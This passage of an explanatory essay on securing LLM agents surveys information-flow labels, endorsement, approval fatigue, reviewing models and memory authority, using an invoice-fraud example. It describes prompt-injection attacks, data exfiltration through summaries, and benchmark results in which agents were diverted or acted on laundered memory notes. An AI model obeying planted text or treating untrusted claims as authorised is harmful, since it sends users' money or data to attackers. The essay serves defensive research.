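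*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) introduces Prudentia, an improvement on FIDES that tells the planner what the labels and policies are and makes it explain why it needs to open a variable before it does so. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, the two systems completed similar shares of tasks when they could ask for approval, but Prudentia needed about 19 approvals in total and FIDES about 37.

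Kolluri and colleagues also question the usual comparison with undefended agents, because companies often require a person to approve every consequential action such an agent takes. Under that requirement, an undefended agent running o3-mini could complete only 24.3% of the tasks on its own. Label checks make an agent more independent by this measure, because it has to ask for approval only when a call fails the check.

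Prudentia did especially well on WASP, a benchmark of attacks planted on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Across four models, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human approvals. Prudentia also usually completed more of the users' tasks, because the planted text no longer distracted the planner. However, those tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and their steps didn't depend on anything an outsider wrote.

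Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on newer models, using AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks:

| Tasks completed out of 21, no attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| CaMeL, with policies | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| ELBA, no policies | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| ELBA, with policies | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

With the policies enforced, CaMeL failed about two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and ELBA failed a little under half. Some of this gap may come from differences between the policies, since Zhou and colleagues wrote ELBA's in a new style that LIO makes possible. Differences of a few tasks out of 21 can also be due to chance, though ELBA also did better in the larger set of runs with attacks. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

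All four models resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks in both systems, even without policies, so these attacks no longer show whether the policies add security. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received an attacker's text, they replaced its instructions with that text, so that it carried out the attack. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This test is more informative than the usual one because its result doesn't depend on how well current models resist manipulation.

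*SPA* shows how much of the protection can come from planning in advance. Using GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, without label checks, the system completed 53.0% of the tasks, and 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding label checks stopped the last four attacks but reduced task completion to 29.0%, because the checker rejected about half of all plans. The labels added little protection here because AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make an agent do something new, which writing the plan first already prevents. Labels matter more for attacks that need no new action, such as altering the account number on a genuine invoice.

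### Misled readers and swayed judgements

The user can still see text that is hidden from the planner. Willison describes an email that makes the quarantined model write a summary containing the user's private data, encoded as a meaningless-looking string, and an invitation to paste the string into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey. If the user does, the data leaks without the assistant making a forbidden call. Costa and colleagues point out that the summary still has its untrusted label, which the program could display next to the text. The label might make some users more careful, but they would still have to decide whether to paste the string.

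A misled user can also put the text back into the system. If the clerk reads the attacker's account number in a summary and repeats it to the payment agent, the number gets the label T, because CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's messages as trusted.

Untrusted text can also sway a model's judgement without containing a command. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a higher score to one that includes the claim that leading experts widely regard it as the best work in its field. The agent makes only tool calls that the user wanted. According to Qu and colleagues, CaMeL provides full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but no protection against this kind of influence.

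They define the missing property as follows:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data, J is the agent's decision, and δ is any added text that doesn't change the correct answer. An agent with this property would give the paper the same score with or without the boast.

Better reasoning might make a reviewer ignore boasts, but it isn't always enough. The words "Approved by finance" on Brandt Paper's invoice don't change whether finance approved it, so the agent should make the same decision without them. A model that reads only the invoice can't tell whether the claim is true, however well it reasons, so it needs the company's own approval records.

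## Who may raise the trust level: people, independent sources and reviewing models

Hiding untrusted text protects the planner, but the company still has to pay bills that arrive by email. The pipeline therefore needs a deliberate endorsement step that changes a label from U (untrusted) to T (trusted).

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) explain in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* that strict rules need such exceptions because most real systems need some untrusted influence, which non-interference forbids. A password checker, for example, has to act on whatever a stranger types. The matching exception for secrecy is declassification, which lets a program release information derived from a secret.

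Endorsement and laundering look identical in a log because both change a label from U to T, but they differ in how the change came about. If the payment agent marks an account number as trusted because the email describes it as verified, the new label is based only on the email's own claim. If a clerk clicks "approve" without reading, the log contains a name, but nobody has checked anything. If the clerk confirms only that Brandt Paper sent an invoice, but the system then trusts every number on it, the new label covers more than the clerk checked.

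Endorsements should at least be easy to find. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) criticise the FIDES rule that lets a Boolean through on the grounds that its influence is limited, because nobody can tell on a given run whether such a value was an intended exception or a leak. In their programming language for agents, endorsement is an explicit command, so an auditor can search for every place where a program uses it. They also prove that endorsing data weakens the integrity guarantee but not the secrecy guarantee.

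### Robust, transparent and non-malleable

Cecchetti and colleagues define safe exceptions by comparing four runs of a program, one for each combination of two possible secrets, s₁ and s₂, and two possible attacks, a₁ and a₂. An attack here is the untrusted input that the attacker supplies.

Robust declassification means that an attacker can't influence which secrets the program releases:

if public(s₁, a₁) = public(s₂, a₁), then public(s₁, a₂) = public(s₂, a₂)

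Here public(s, a) is everything an outsider can observe when the program runs with secret s under attack a. If one attack fails to reveal which secret the program holds, every other attack must fail too. Microsoft's sample messaging policy applies this idea by ensuring that a prompt injection alone can't make the agent share data with new readers.

Transparent endorsement swaps the roles of secrets and attacks:

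if trusted(s₁, a₁) = trusted(s₁, a₂), then trusted(s₂, a₁) = trusted(s₂, a₂)

Here trusted(s, a) is all the trusted data in the run. Secrets must not affect how much influence an attacker gains through endorsement. In practice, a program may endorse only data that its author could have read. (Both definitions leave out some trivial cases, such as an attacker who learns nothing only because the attack was badly chosen.)

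Cecchetti and colleagues use a sealed-bid auction to show why trust should depend on secrecy. Bob can't read Alice's secret bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" as a formula. If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid as his own free choice, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without learning the amount of either bid.

The same mistake could occur in the invoice pipeline. Suppose the company gives each supplier a secret code and accepts a change of bank account only if the request contains the code. The code is evidence only if the sender supplied it. If an agent fills in missing fields from the company's own records, it will add the code to anyone's request. Transparent endorsement rules this out, because the sender could not have read what the agent added to the request.

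Each exception can affect later ones, since endorsed data may influence what a program later declassifies. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore guarantee robust declassification alone only for programs that never endorse, and transparent endorsement alone only for programs that never declassify. Non-malleable information flow combines the two for programs that do both. It applies both tests at each point in a run, but compares two attacks only while they have produced the same trusted data, and two secrets only while they have produced the same public data. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it.

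A type checker enforces these properties before the program runs. One rule, especially important for agents, is that a program may endorse data only in a trusted context. If the program has branched on the contents of an email, it can't endorse anything inside that branch, so the email can't trigger its own endorsement.

These conditions limit who can influence an endorsement, but they don't require anyone to check anything. A program can satisfy all of them while endorsing every incoming account number. A designer still has to add a check, and the email must not be able to influence that check either. Together, these requirements form the core rule for endorsement: untrusted data may not be used as evidence of its own trustworthiness or trigger its own promotion.

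An endorsement also needs a limited scope. In *PerMIT*, a confirmation covers one exact value for one named tool, and a computer-checked proof shows that the user either typed every argument that reaches a sensitive tool or confirmed it for that tool. But the confirmation isn't tied to a purpose, a time or the call's other arguments. If a clerk once confirms an account number for a refund to a courier, the agent may later send Brandt Paper's money there without asking again. For payments, the company should tie each account to a supplier.

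### Approving actions or endorsing data

The simplest way to add a check is to ask a person, either about each action or about the data behind the actions. Kolluri and colleagues compare the two using a to-do list of ten items that arrives in a harmless but untrusted email. Each item needs a consequential tool call, so a planner that reads the email has to ask for ten approvals. If the user endorses the email first, the context label stays at T and the agent completes all ten items after one interruption.

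Someone who approves an action sees what the agent is about to do, including any mistake in how it read the list, while someone who endorses the email sees only the text, before the agent has interpreted it. Endorsement therefore works well when the person can judge the whole text and would accept any reasonable reading of it. It works poorly for a folder of forty invoices, where one click would also endorse the account ending in 7702.

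Prudentia can either ask for endorsement or open the data with its untrusted label. In one run, a user asked for a summary of some appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia opened the untrusted text without asking for endorsement, because it only had to show the user the results. The planner has to make this choice before it reads the text, so the text cannot prompt the planner to ask for endorsement. Prudentia has no equivalent option for declassifying data in advance, because whether data should be shared depends on who will receive it.

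Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent depends on people in two ways. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of interventions in the tasks that the agent completes:

HITL load = sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks

Here τᵢ is the agent's sequence of tool calls in task i, and v(τᵢ) is the number of those calls that need a person's approval. The task completion rate with at most k interventions is

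TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) ÷ (number of all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes entirely on its own, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes if it may ask as often as it likes. In the AgentDojo results below, the ordinary agent has to ask before every consequential action:

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
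| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 28.0% | 63.1% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Ordinary | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Ordinary | 32.8% | 62.9% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 68.5% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
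| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia depends on a planner that can reason about labels. With GPT-5, it completed more tasks than the other agents and rarely needed help. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks on its own than FIDES, and the ordinary agent would have completed the most tasks for a user willing to approve one action per task. Prudentia also costs roughly 4 to 6 US cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

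The HITL load can be misleading because it excludes failed tasks. FIDES's load with GPT-4o is low partly because it fails tasks that would have needed approvals. TCR@k doesn't have this problem because failed tasks lower it.

The WASP results by model are below, with GitLab first and Reddit second. Prudentia's approvals are left out because it needed none:

| Model | Approvals per task, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, Prudentia |
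|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.87 / 1.56 | 64.6% / 36.1% | 75.0% / 55.6% |
| o1 | 3.08 / 1.67 | 62.5% / 47.2% | 85.4% / 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 3.65 / 1.08 | 72.9% / 25.0% | 72.9% / 58.3% |
| o4-mini | 3.06 / 1.00 | 64.6% / 36.1% | 72.9% / 63.9% |

No people took part in either test. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would approve them in a successful run. They therefore measured how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not whether that person would notice a bad request.

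### Approval fatigue

People who face constant requests stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session.

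Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

Incident reports support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't give users enough information. For example, it might show a short command that runs a script but not what the script does.

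Fatigue also makes past approvals a bad guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that turned repeated clicks into a standing permission would be laundering, because it would treat habitual approval as a deliberate decision.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan, but the difference still suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with a stream of small ones. This is a reason to have a person endorse data once, at a point where they can judge it.

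### What a dialog should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a dialog's design matters. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private.

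Their dialog quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect in one sentence, in this case that the attachment contains data from the raw rows and will go to the auditor. Each claim links to the events behind it. The facts come from a separate recorder, never from the agent's description. If evidence is missing, the dialog shows what is missing. If the agent changes the action after the review, the system checks the action again.

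Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four dialogs:

| Dialog | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, instruction and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

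Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it well is less certain. After adjustment, the new dialog lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

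Even with the best dialog, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and the study was too short to measure fatigue. Half the requests they saw were unsafe. A real clerk might see one unsafe request in a thousand, and would probably catch a smaller share of them. A good dialog is therefore worth having, but only if the labels ensure that it rarely appears.

For invoice 2081, a conventional dialog would ask whether to pay Brandt Paper €8,400, and the clerk would have no reason to refuse. A better one would contain the following:

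| What the clerk needs to know | Invoice 2081 |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | Pay whatever is due this week |
| The exact action | Transfer €8,400 to the account ending in 7702 |
| Origin of the account number | An email from Brandt Paper's address |
| What the company's records contain | The signed contract lists an account ending in 3310 |
| Whether the company can undo it | The company may not get the money back |

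*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends the last item, so that irreversible actions get stronger warnings. Microsoft suggests showing the origin of untrusted data, but here the origin alone might reassure the clerk, because the email did come from the supplier's usual address. The comparison with the contract is the line that exposes the fraud, and ordinary software can produce it without asking anyone.

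### Independent sources

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, turn such comparisons into a general method for agents that work through a computer's screen. Their system, SA-CUA, endorses a value in three steps:

1. A component that has never seen the value works out what to expect, using only trusted sources. The expectation can be one value, a list of acceptable values or a pattern.
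2. Ordinary software compares the value with the expectation. No model takes part in this step.
3. If they match, the program changes the value's label to T and shows the value to the planner.

An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't make it accept a value of their choice. Seip and colleagues reject the easier method of asking a second model whether the value looks right, because that model would have to read the value, which could contain text written to persuade it.

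In the invoice pipeline, the program could use the supplier number on the company's own purchase order to look up Brandt Paper in a supplier registry. The registry lists an account ending in 3310, but the email gives one ending in 7702, so the program would stop the transfer. Even if the numbers had matched, the program wouldn't need to endorse the one in the email, because it could pay the account in the registry.

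The case is harder when a supplier really has changed banks, because the registry still contains the old account number and the company needs other evidence for the new one. Suppose the supplier's email arrives twice, once in the clerk's mailbox and once in a shared folder. The two copies would agree even if the account number were false. Suppose instead that purchasing staff call the supplier at the phone number in the contract and update the registry, and the bank separately confirms that the account belongs to Brandt Paper.

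| Evidence | Who could have written it | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one email | Anyone with access to Brandt Paper's mailbox | The email contains this number |
| Registry entry | The company's purchasing staff | The supplier gave the company this number by phone |
| Bank's confirmation | The bank | Brandt Paper holds this account |

The probability that a false number passes two checks is

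P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

Suppose a false number passes the registry check 2% of the time and the bank's check 1% of the time. If the checks fail for unrelated reasons, it passes both in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of cases, or one in 5,000. A second copy of an email always repeats the false number in the first, so the second factor is 1 and checking the copy adds nothing.

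Listing the possible writers of each source makes it easier to see whether the sources are independent. The copies share a writer, while the registry and the bank don't. But the registry is independent only as long as nobody updates it from emails. If a clerk copies 7702 from the email into the registry, that step launders the number, and the later comparison will succeed.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks in which an attacker replaces a correct value with a false one of the same type, such as one email address with another. A rule that limits only the type of an answer can't stop this. The last column shows a separate set of 99 web tasks without attacks:

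| Model | Agent | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No defence | 43.6% | 53.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CaMeL for computer use | 0% | 18.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | No defence | 38.5% | 60.3% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | CaMeL for computer use | 0% | 29.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 69.2% | 49.5% |

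(An attack on Qwen counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs. The researchers ran GPT-5.6-Luna once.)

Stronger models resist more of these attacks without help. On ten hard tasks from several of the test sets, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. Checking the address against a contact book would have stopped both messages.

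SA-CUA's zero depends on which sources the researchers chose to trust. They trust the planner's own knowledge and accept GitHub as a reference even though strangers can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

A more basic cause of the drop on ordinary tasks is that some information has no second source. If a user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, often only the seller's page has that information. Instructions are harder still to confirm. The to-do list in Kolluri and colleagues' example isn't true or false, so no registry can confirm it, and only someone with authority over the ten jobs can endorse it. SA-CUA sends a request such as "follow the instructions on screen" back to the user before it starts, because the request gives the program nothing to compare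 the instructions with.

### Reviewing models

People get tired and registries have gaps, so developers also use models to review what other models do. AI-control researchers, who study how to get useful work safely from models that may act against their operators, use a trusted model to check a less trusted one.

A reviewer can only be as good as the evidence it receives. Let A(w) be the account that an agent gives of a situation w, and let R be the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer reads nothing but that account, then

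if A(w₁) = A(w₂), then R(A(w₁)) = R(A(w₂))

Suppose Brandt Paper's Friday invoice is either genuine or has a bank account changed by an attacker. If the payment agent writes "invoice 2081, €8,400, due today" in both cases, even a more capable reviewer can't tell them apart from that text. The reviewer relies on the description, including any omissions and errors, and its approval then makes the description look confirmed, much like the circular support in Romanchuk and Bondar's self-licensing theorem. Hu found that reviewers approve risky actions more often when a handoff drops the note that a claim is unverified.

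The obvious remedy is to let the reviewer see the original evidence. But that evidence includes the text that may have misled the agent, and the reviewer is also a language model. Google avoided this problem in its Chrome browser by giving the reviewer very little to read. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how it works:

1. The planner reads web pages and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart.
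2. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content.
3. It decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and vetoes it if not.
4. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan. If it keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

Chrome applies the same separation to the choice of websites. The planner may propose a new site, but a component that reads no untrusted content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The agent also has to ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and is designed to pause before it makes a payment or sends a message. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still describes the critic as working only from metadata and says a person must approve high-stakes actions. Neither article reports how many harmful actions the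 critic stops.

The critic is independent of the agent because it compares the action with the user's goal, not with the agent's reasons. It should be good at detecting the wrong kind of action, such as an email sent during a shopping trip, but it is much less suited to detecting a wrong detail. To a similar critic, the transfer for invoice 2081 would look like a payment to a supplier, which fits the clerk's goal of paying suppliers. The critic would need the supplier registry to detect that the account was wrong.

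GitHub Next's *Canary* takes the opposite approach. It lets its reviewers read the untrusted text before a more powerful agent does, but limits their output. Three models from different developers, none with any tools, each classify the text as harmful or harmless. The program lets the text through only if at least two classify it as harmless, and an unclear result blocks it.

GitHub Next tested reviewing models on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The best group of three cheap models missed 4 of the 295 harmful inputs and blocked no harmless ones. A single expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, missed 3. Cheap models from different developers therefore did nearly as well together as a strong one. The harmful inputs came from existing collections, so the test doesn't show how the group would do against an attack designed for it.

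A message can also be harmless without being trustworthy. Canary's reviewers look for specific kinds of harm, such as an attempt to manipulate the agent. The email with invoice 2081 contains none, so they would be right to let it through. But if the program then changed the email's label to T, it would be treating the absence of an attack on the model as evidence that the bank account can be trusted.

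A reviewing model is therefore better used to block actions than to endorse them. It can stop an action that the labels would have allowed, and if it blocks one wrongly, the company loses some time. Its approval should leave the label unchanged. The transfer for invoice 2081 would still carry the label U after every model had approved it, and the bank tool would block the payment until someone with authority, or a source outside the supplier's mailbox, confirmed the account.

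## How stored memories gain authority

On Friday, the bank tool will block payment of invoice 2081 only if the line in memory still has the label U. If the memory stored only the line's text, without the label, the payment agent's prompt doesn't show where the account number came from.

### From a conversation to a note

Agents with long-term memory use a memory writer, usually a model with its own prompt, to pick out what could be useful later from a session and write each item as a one-sentence note. In a later session, the program retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the planner's prompt. Each message in the original conversation had a role, such as user or tool, but the notes don't keep it unless the developer has arranged for that.

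*When Memory Becomes Authority*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a note that reads "The user lives in Seattle". The user may have said so, or a tool may have returned a third party's report that said so. The note is the same in both cases, but only the user's own statement would justify changing the address in the user's profile. The paper calls this authority collapse, because the note keeps the claim but loses the limits on what its source could authorise. The paper's test for it is whether

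uses that the note implies ⊄ uses that its source permits

The symbol ⊄ means that at least one item on the left is missing on the right. The paper sorts notes under three labels:

| Label | Source in the benchmark | What the note may do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The user said it or endorsed it | Supply a detail of a protected action |
| Attested | The assistant said it | Serve as a record of that statement, but not as the user's wish |
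| Unendorsed | A tool returned it | Serve as background until the user approves it |

These labels don't rank notes by how likely they are to be true. A calendar tool can be completely reliable about a free slot on Tuesday, but that doesn't show the user wants to book it.

### Histories that differ only in who spoke

The paper's benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, starts from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and telecom companies. The researchers wrote two versions of a short exchange to add to each conversation. In one example, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. The user mentions living in a city called Asterhaven in one version, and in the other the tool's reply includes a third-party report that the user lives there. The two versions are otherwise the same.

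Later, the user asks for something that depends on the home city without naming it, so the agent has to get it from memory. The same tool call is required after the first history and forbidden after the second. The researchers made seven kinds of pair for each conversation, or 350 pairs. In other kinds of pair, an outside procedure could turn into a standing rule, or an assistant's suggestion into the user's decision.

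They combined seven memory writers with seven models. Five of the writers used prompts adapted from the memory systems Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and the other two were the researchers' own. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the writer turned at least some unauthorised claims into notes that read like established facts, wishes or rules. These are the averages for each model:

| Model | Unauthorised claim gained authority | Unauthorised claim kept its limits | Unauthorised claim forgotten | User's own claim remembered |
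|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.2% | 6.0% | 88.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.0% | 6.7% | 87.3% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.4% | 7.2% | 76.4% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 3.6% | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.7% | 16.1% | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.5% | 8.9% | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 9.0% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| All seven | 17.8% | 8.2% | 74.0% | 61.5% |

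GPT-5.5's failure rate was about a sixth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, mostly because it stored fewer unauthorised claims. Of those it stored, about 47% gained authority, compared with 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The only combination with no failures, GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 prompt, stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims. Not storing a claim prevents its misuse, but GPT-5.5 also failed to store almost half of what users said about themselves.

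To separate the two effects, the researchers marked the claim in each conversation and told the writer to save it:

| Instructions to the writer | Unauthorised claim gained authority | Unauthorised claim remembered | User's own claim remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save what is useful | 21.6% | 25.3% | 58.0% |
| Also save the marked claim | 55.8% | 83.5% | 98.2% |
| Also preserve who said it and whether the user endorsed it | 9.9% | 82.5% | 98.6% |

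GPT-5.5's rate rose from 6.9% to 44.9% with the claim marked, so its low score had depended on which claims it happened to save. The paper concludes from the last row that the main weakness is in the models and that prompts can't remove it. I think prompts help more than this suggests, since one added paragraph cut the failures by more than four fifths. Results still ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, so a developer can't rely on the paragraph alone.

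The researchers ran the adapted prompts in a common test program, not in the products themselves, which may store more than the text of a note. The rates therefore describe what models do with typical instructions, and customers of Mem0 or Letta can't treat these rates as the risk of using those products.

### What agents do with the notes

In a second test, the researchers skipped the writing step and gave each model a note together with the later request. The figures are averages over the seven models:

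| What the model received | Forbidden actions taken | Required actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The bare note | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The bare note and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| A note that names its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare note, labelled by the least trusted source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The bare note with its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
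| A note that names its source, with its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row had to be about equal because both histories lead to the same bare note and the same request. No model, however capable, could tell the forbidden case from the required one. The general warning made models act less often in both cases because they still couldn't tell them apart.

The third row is more informative because the model could read that a third party had made the claim. It still took the forbidden action in 40.5% of cases. Hu found a similar weakness in models that approve requests.

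The cautious rule from information-flow control, applied to a whole conversation, labels every note by the conversation's least trusted source. Every conversation in the benchmark contained tool results, so every note became "unendorsed", including notes of what users had said about themselves. The models then took only 5.1% of the required actions, compared with 53.9% when each note had its own label. In tests of the whole process, from conversation to action, the rule blocked every forbidden action and every required one. Label creep also continues across sessions. A new session normally gives the agent a clean context, but the first stored note it reads lowers the context label again.

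Models still took some forbidden actions when the labels were correct, because the researchers only put the labels into the prompt and asked the model to respect them. GPT-5.4 mini acted on 33.1% of the bare notes marked "unendorsed", while the other six models each acted on at most 1.7%. A program outside the model could have refused all of these calls if it knew which note had supplied the argument.

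### Recovering the label

The researchers also tested whether a model could work out the labels. Qwen3.7-Max read each numbered conversation along with the finished notes and picked the message that most directly established each note. Ordinary software then turned that message's role into a label. Of 4,453 notes, 98.7% received the same label as in a stricter reference labelling, and 0.6% received one that was too generous.

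With these labels, forbidden actions in the complete process fell from 59 out of 350 to none, while required actions went from 139 to 140. Choosing a source for each note thus avoided the cost of the cautious rule. (The agent still failed most of the required tasks, partly because the writer had forgotten 94 of the 350 claims.)

The zero is weaker evidence than 350 cases suggest, because the cases come from only 50 conversations. Counting conversations instead, as the paper does for its error margins in such cases, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The labelling model also reads the tool results, so an attacker could write "as the user confirmed earlier" into a web page to make the model choose the wrong message. The benchmark includes no attacks on the labelling step. In the invoice pipeline, I would accept a label chosen this way for a delivery preference but not for a bank account.

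### Keeping the evidence with the claim

A memory can also record its sources while it writes. MEMIR, the typed memory that Jin and colleagues built, stores several kinds of item separately:

- **Spans** are the original words of the conversation, grouped into pages.
- **Cues**, such as names, dates and topics, help the search find things.
- **Claims** are statements that a model derived from the spans, and each must link to at least one of them.

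In MEMIR, only claims can serve as facts in an answer. If a search finds a cue or a span, the system follows its link to a claim, and it discards the result if no claim is linked. In one test case, an early page puts a meeting at 3 p.m. and a later one moves it to 4 p.m. The system finds both, uses the later claim as the answer and keeps the earlier one as history. On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100, and the best of five other memory systems scored 40.7.

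These tests check whether answers are correct, not whether an agent may act on them. MEMIR would accept "Brandt Paper's account ends in 7702" as a supported claim because the email contains those digits. But a program could follow MEMIR's links to the email and label the claim U, which it couldn't do with a bare sentence.

Labeling a stored note by how trustworthy its sources are works only if the note cites all of them, and notes often don't. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) checked 400 notes that two memory systems had written from long conversations, first against the passages each note cited and then against a wider search of the earlier conversation. Of the notes that their citations didn't support, nearly 60% had support elsewhere in the conversation. If an uncited passage came from an outsider, a label based only on the citations would rate the note as more trustworthy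 than it is.

Even after the wider search, 17% to 21% of all notes remained unsupported. Some of these combine true pieces into something nobody said. For example, a user mentions a move to Boston and a new job, and the note says the user moved because of the job. Origin labels can't catch this kind of error. Suppose the clerk tells the agent that Brandt Paper is changing banks, and later that the new courier's account ends in 5519. If the memory writer merges these into "Brandt Paper's new account ends in 5519", the note is wrong even though every source is trusted. Having a model check notes before saving them helped little, since the models Liu and Zhao tested let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones.

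### Summaries that pass a filter

Instead of tracking sources, developers might scan each note for harmful content. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on simulated Reddit threads, running each thread twice. The first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both runs and received a running summary of the thread along with the message they were answering. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual limit.

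Across 200 pairs of hostile and neutral runs with GPT-4o mini, every summary scored below 0.5 for toxicity, so a filter with that threshold would have passed them all. The summaries of the hostile runs left out the insults but still described the conflict, and replies in those runs had an average toxicity of 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the neutral runs.

The summary accounts for only part of the difference, because the replying agents could also read the message before theirs. When they received only the summary, the gap shrank from 0.140 to 0.097. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of GPT-4o mini, the gap was only 0.015 even when agents received both the summary and the preceding message. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and both models are now old.

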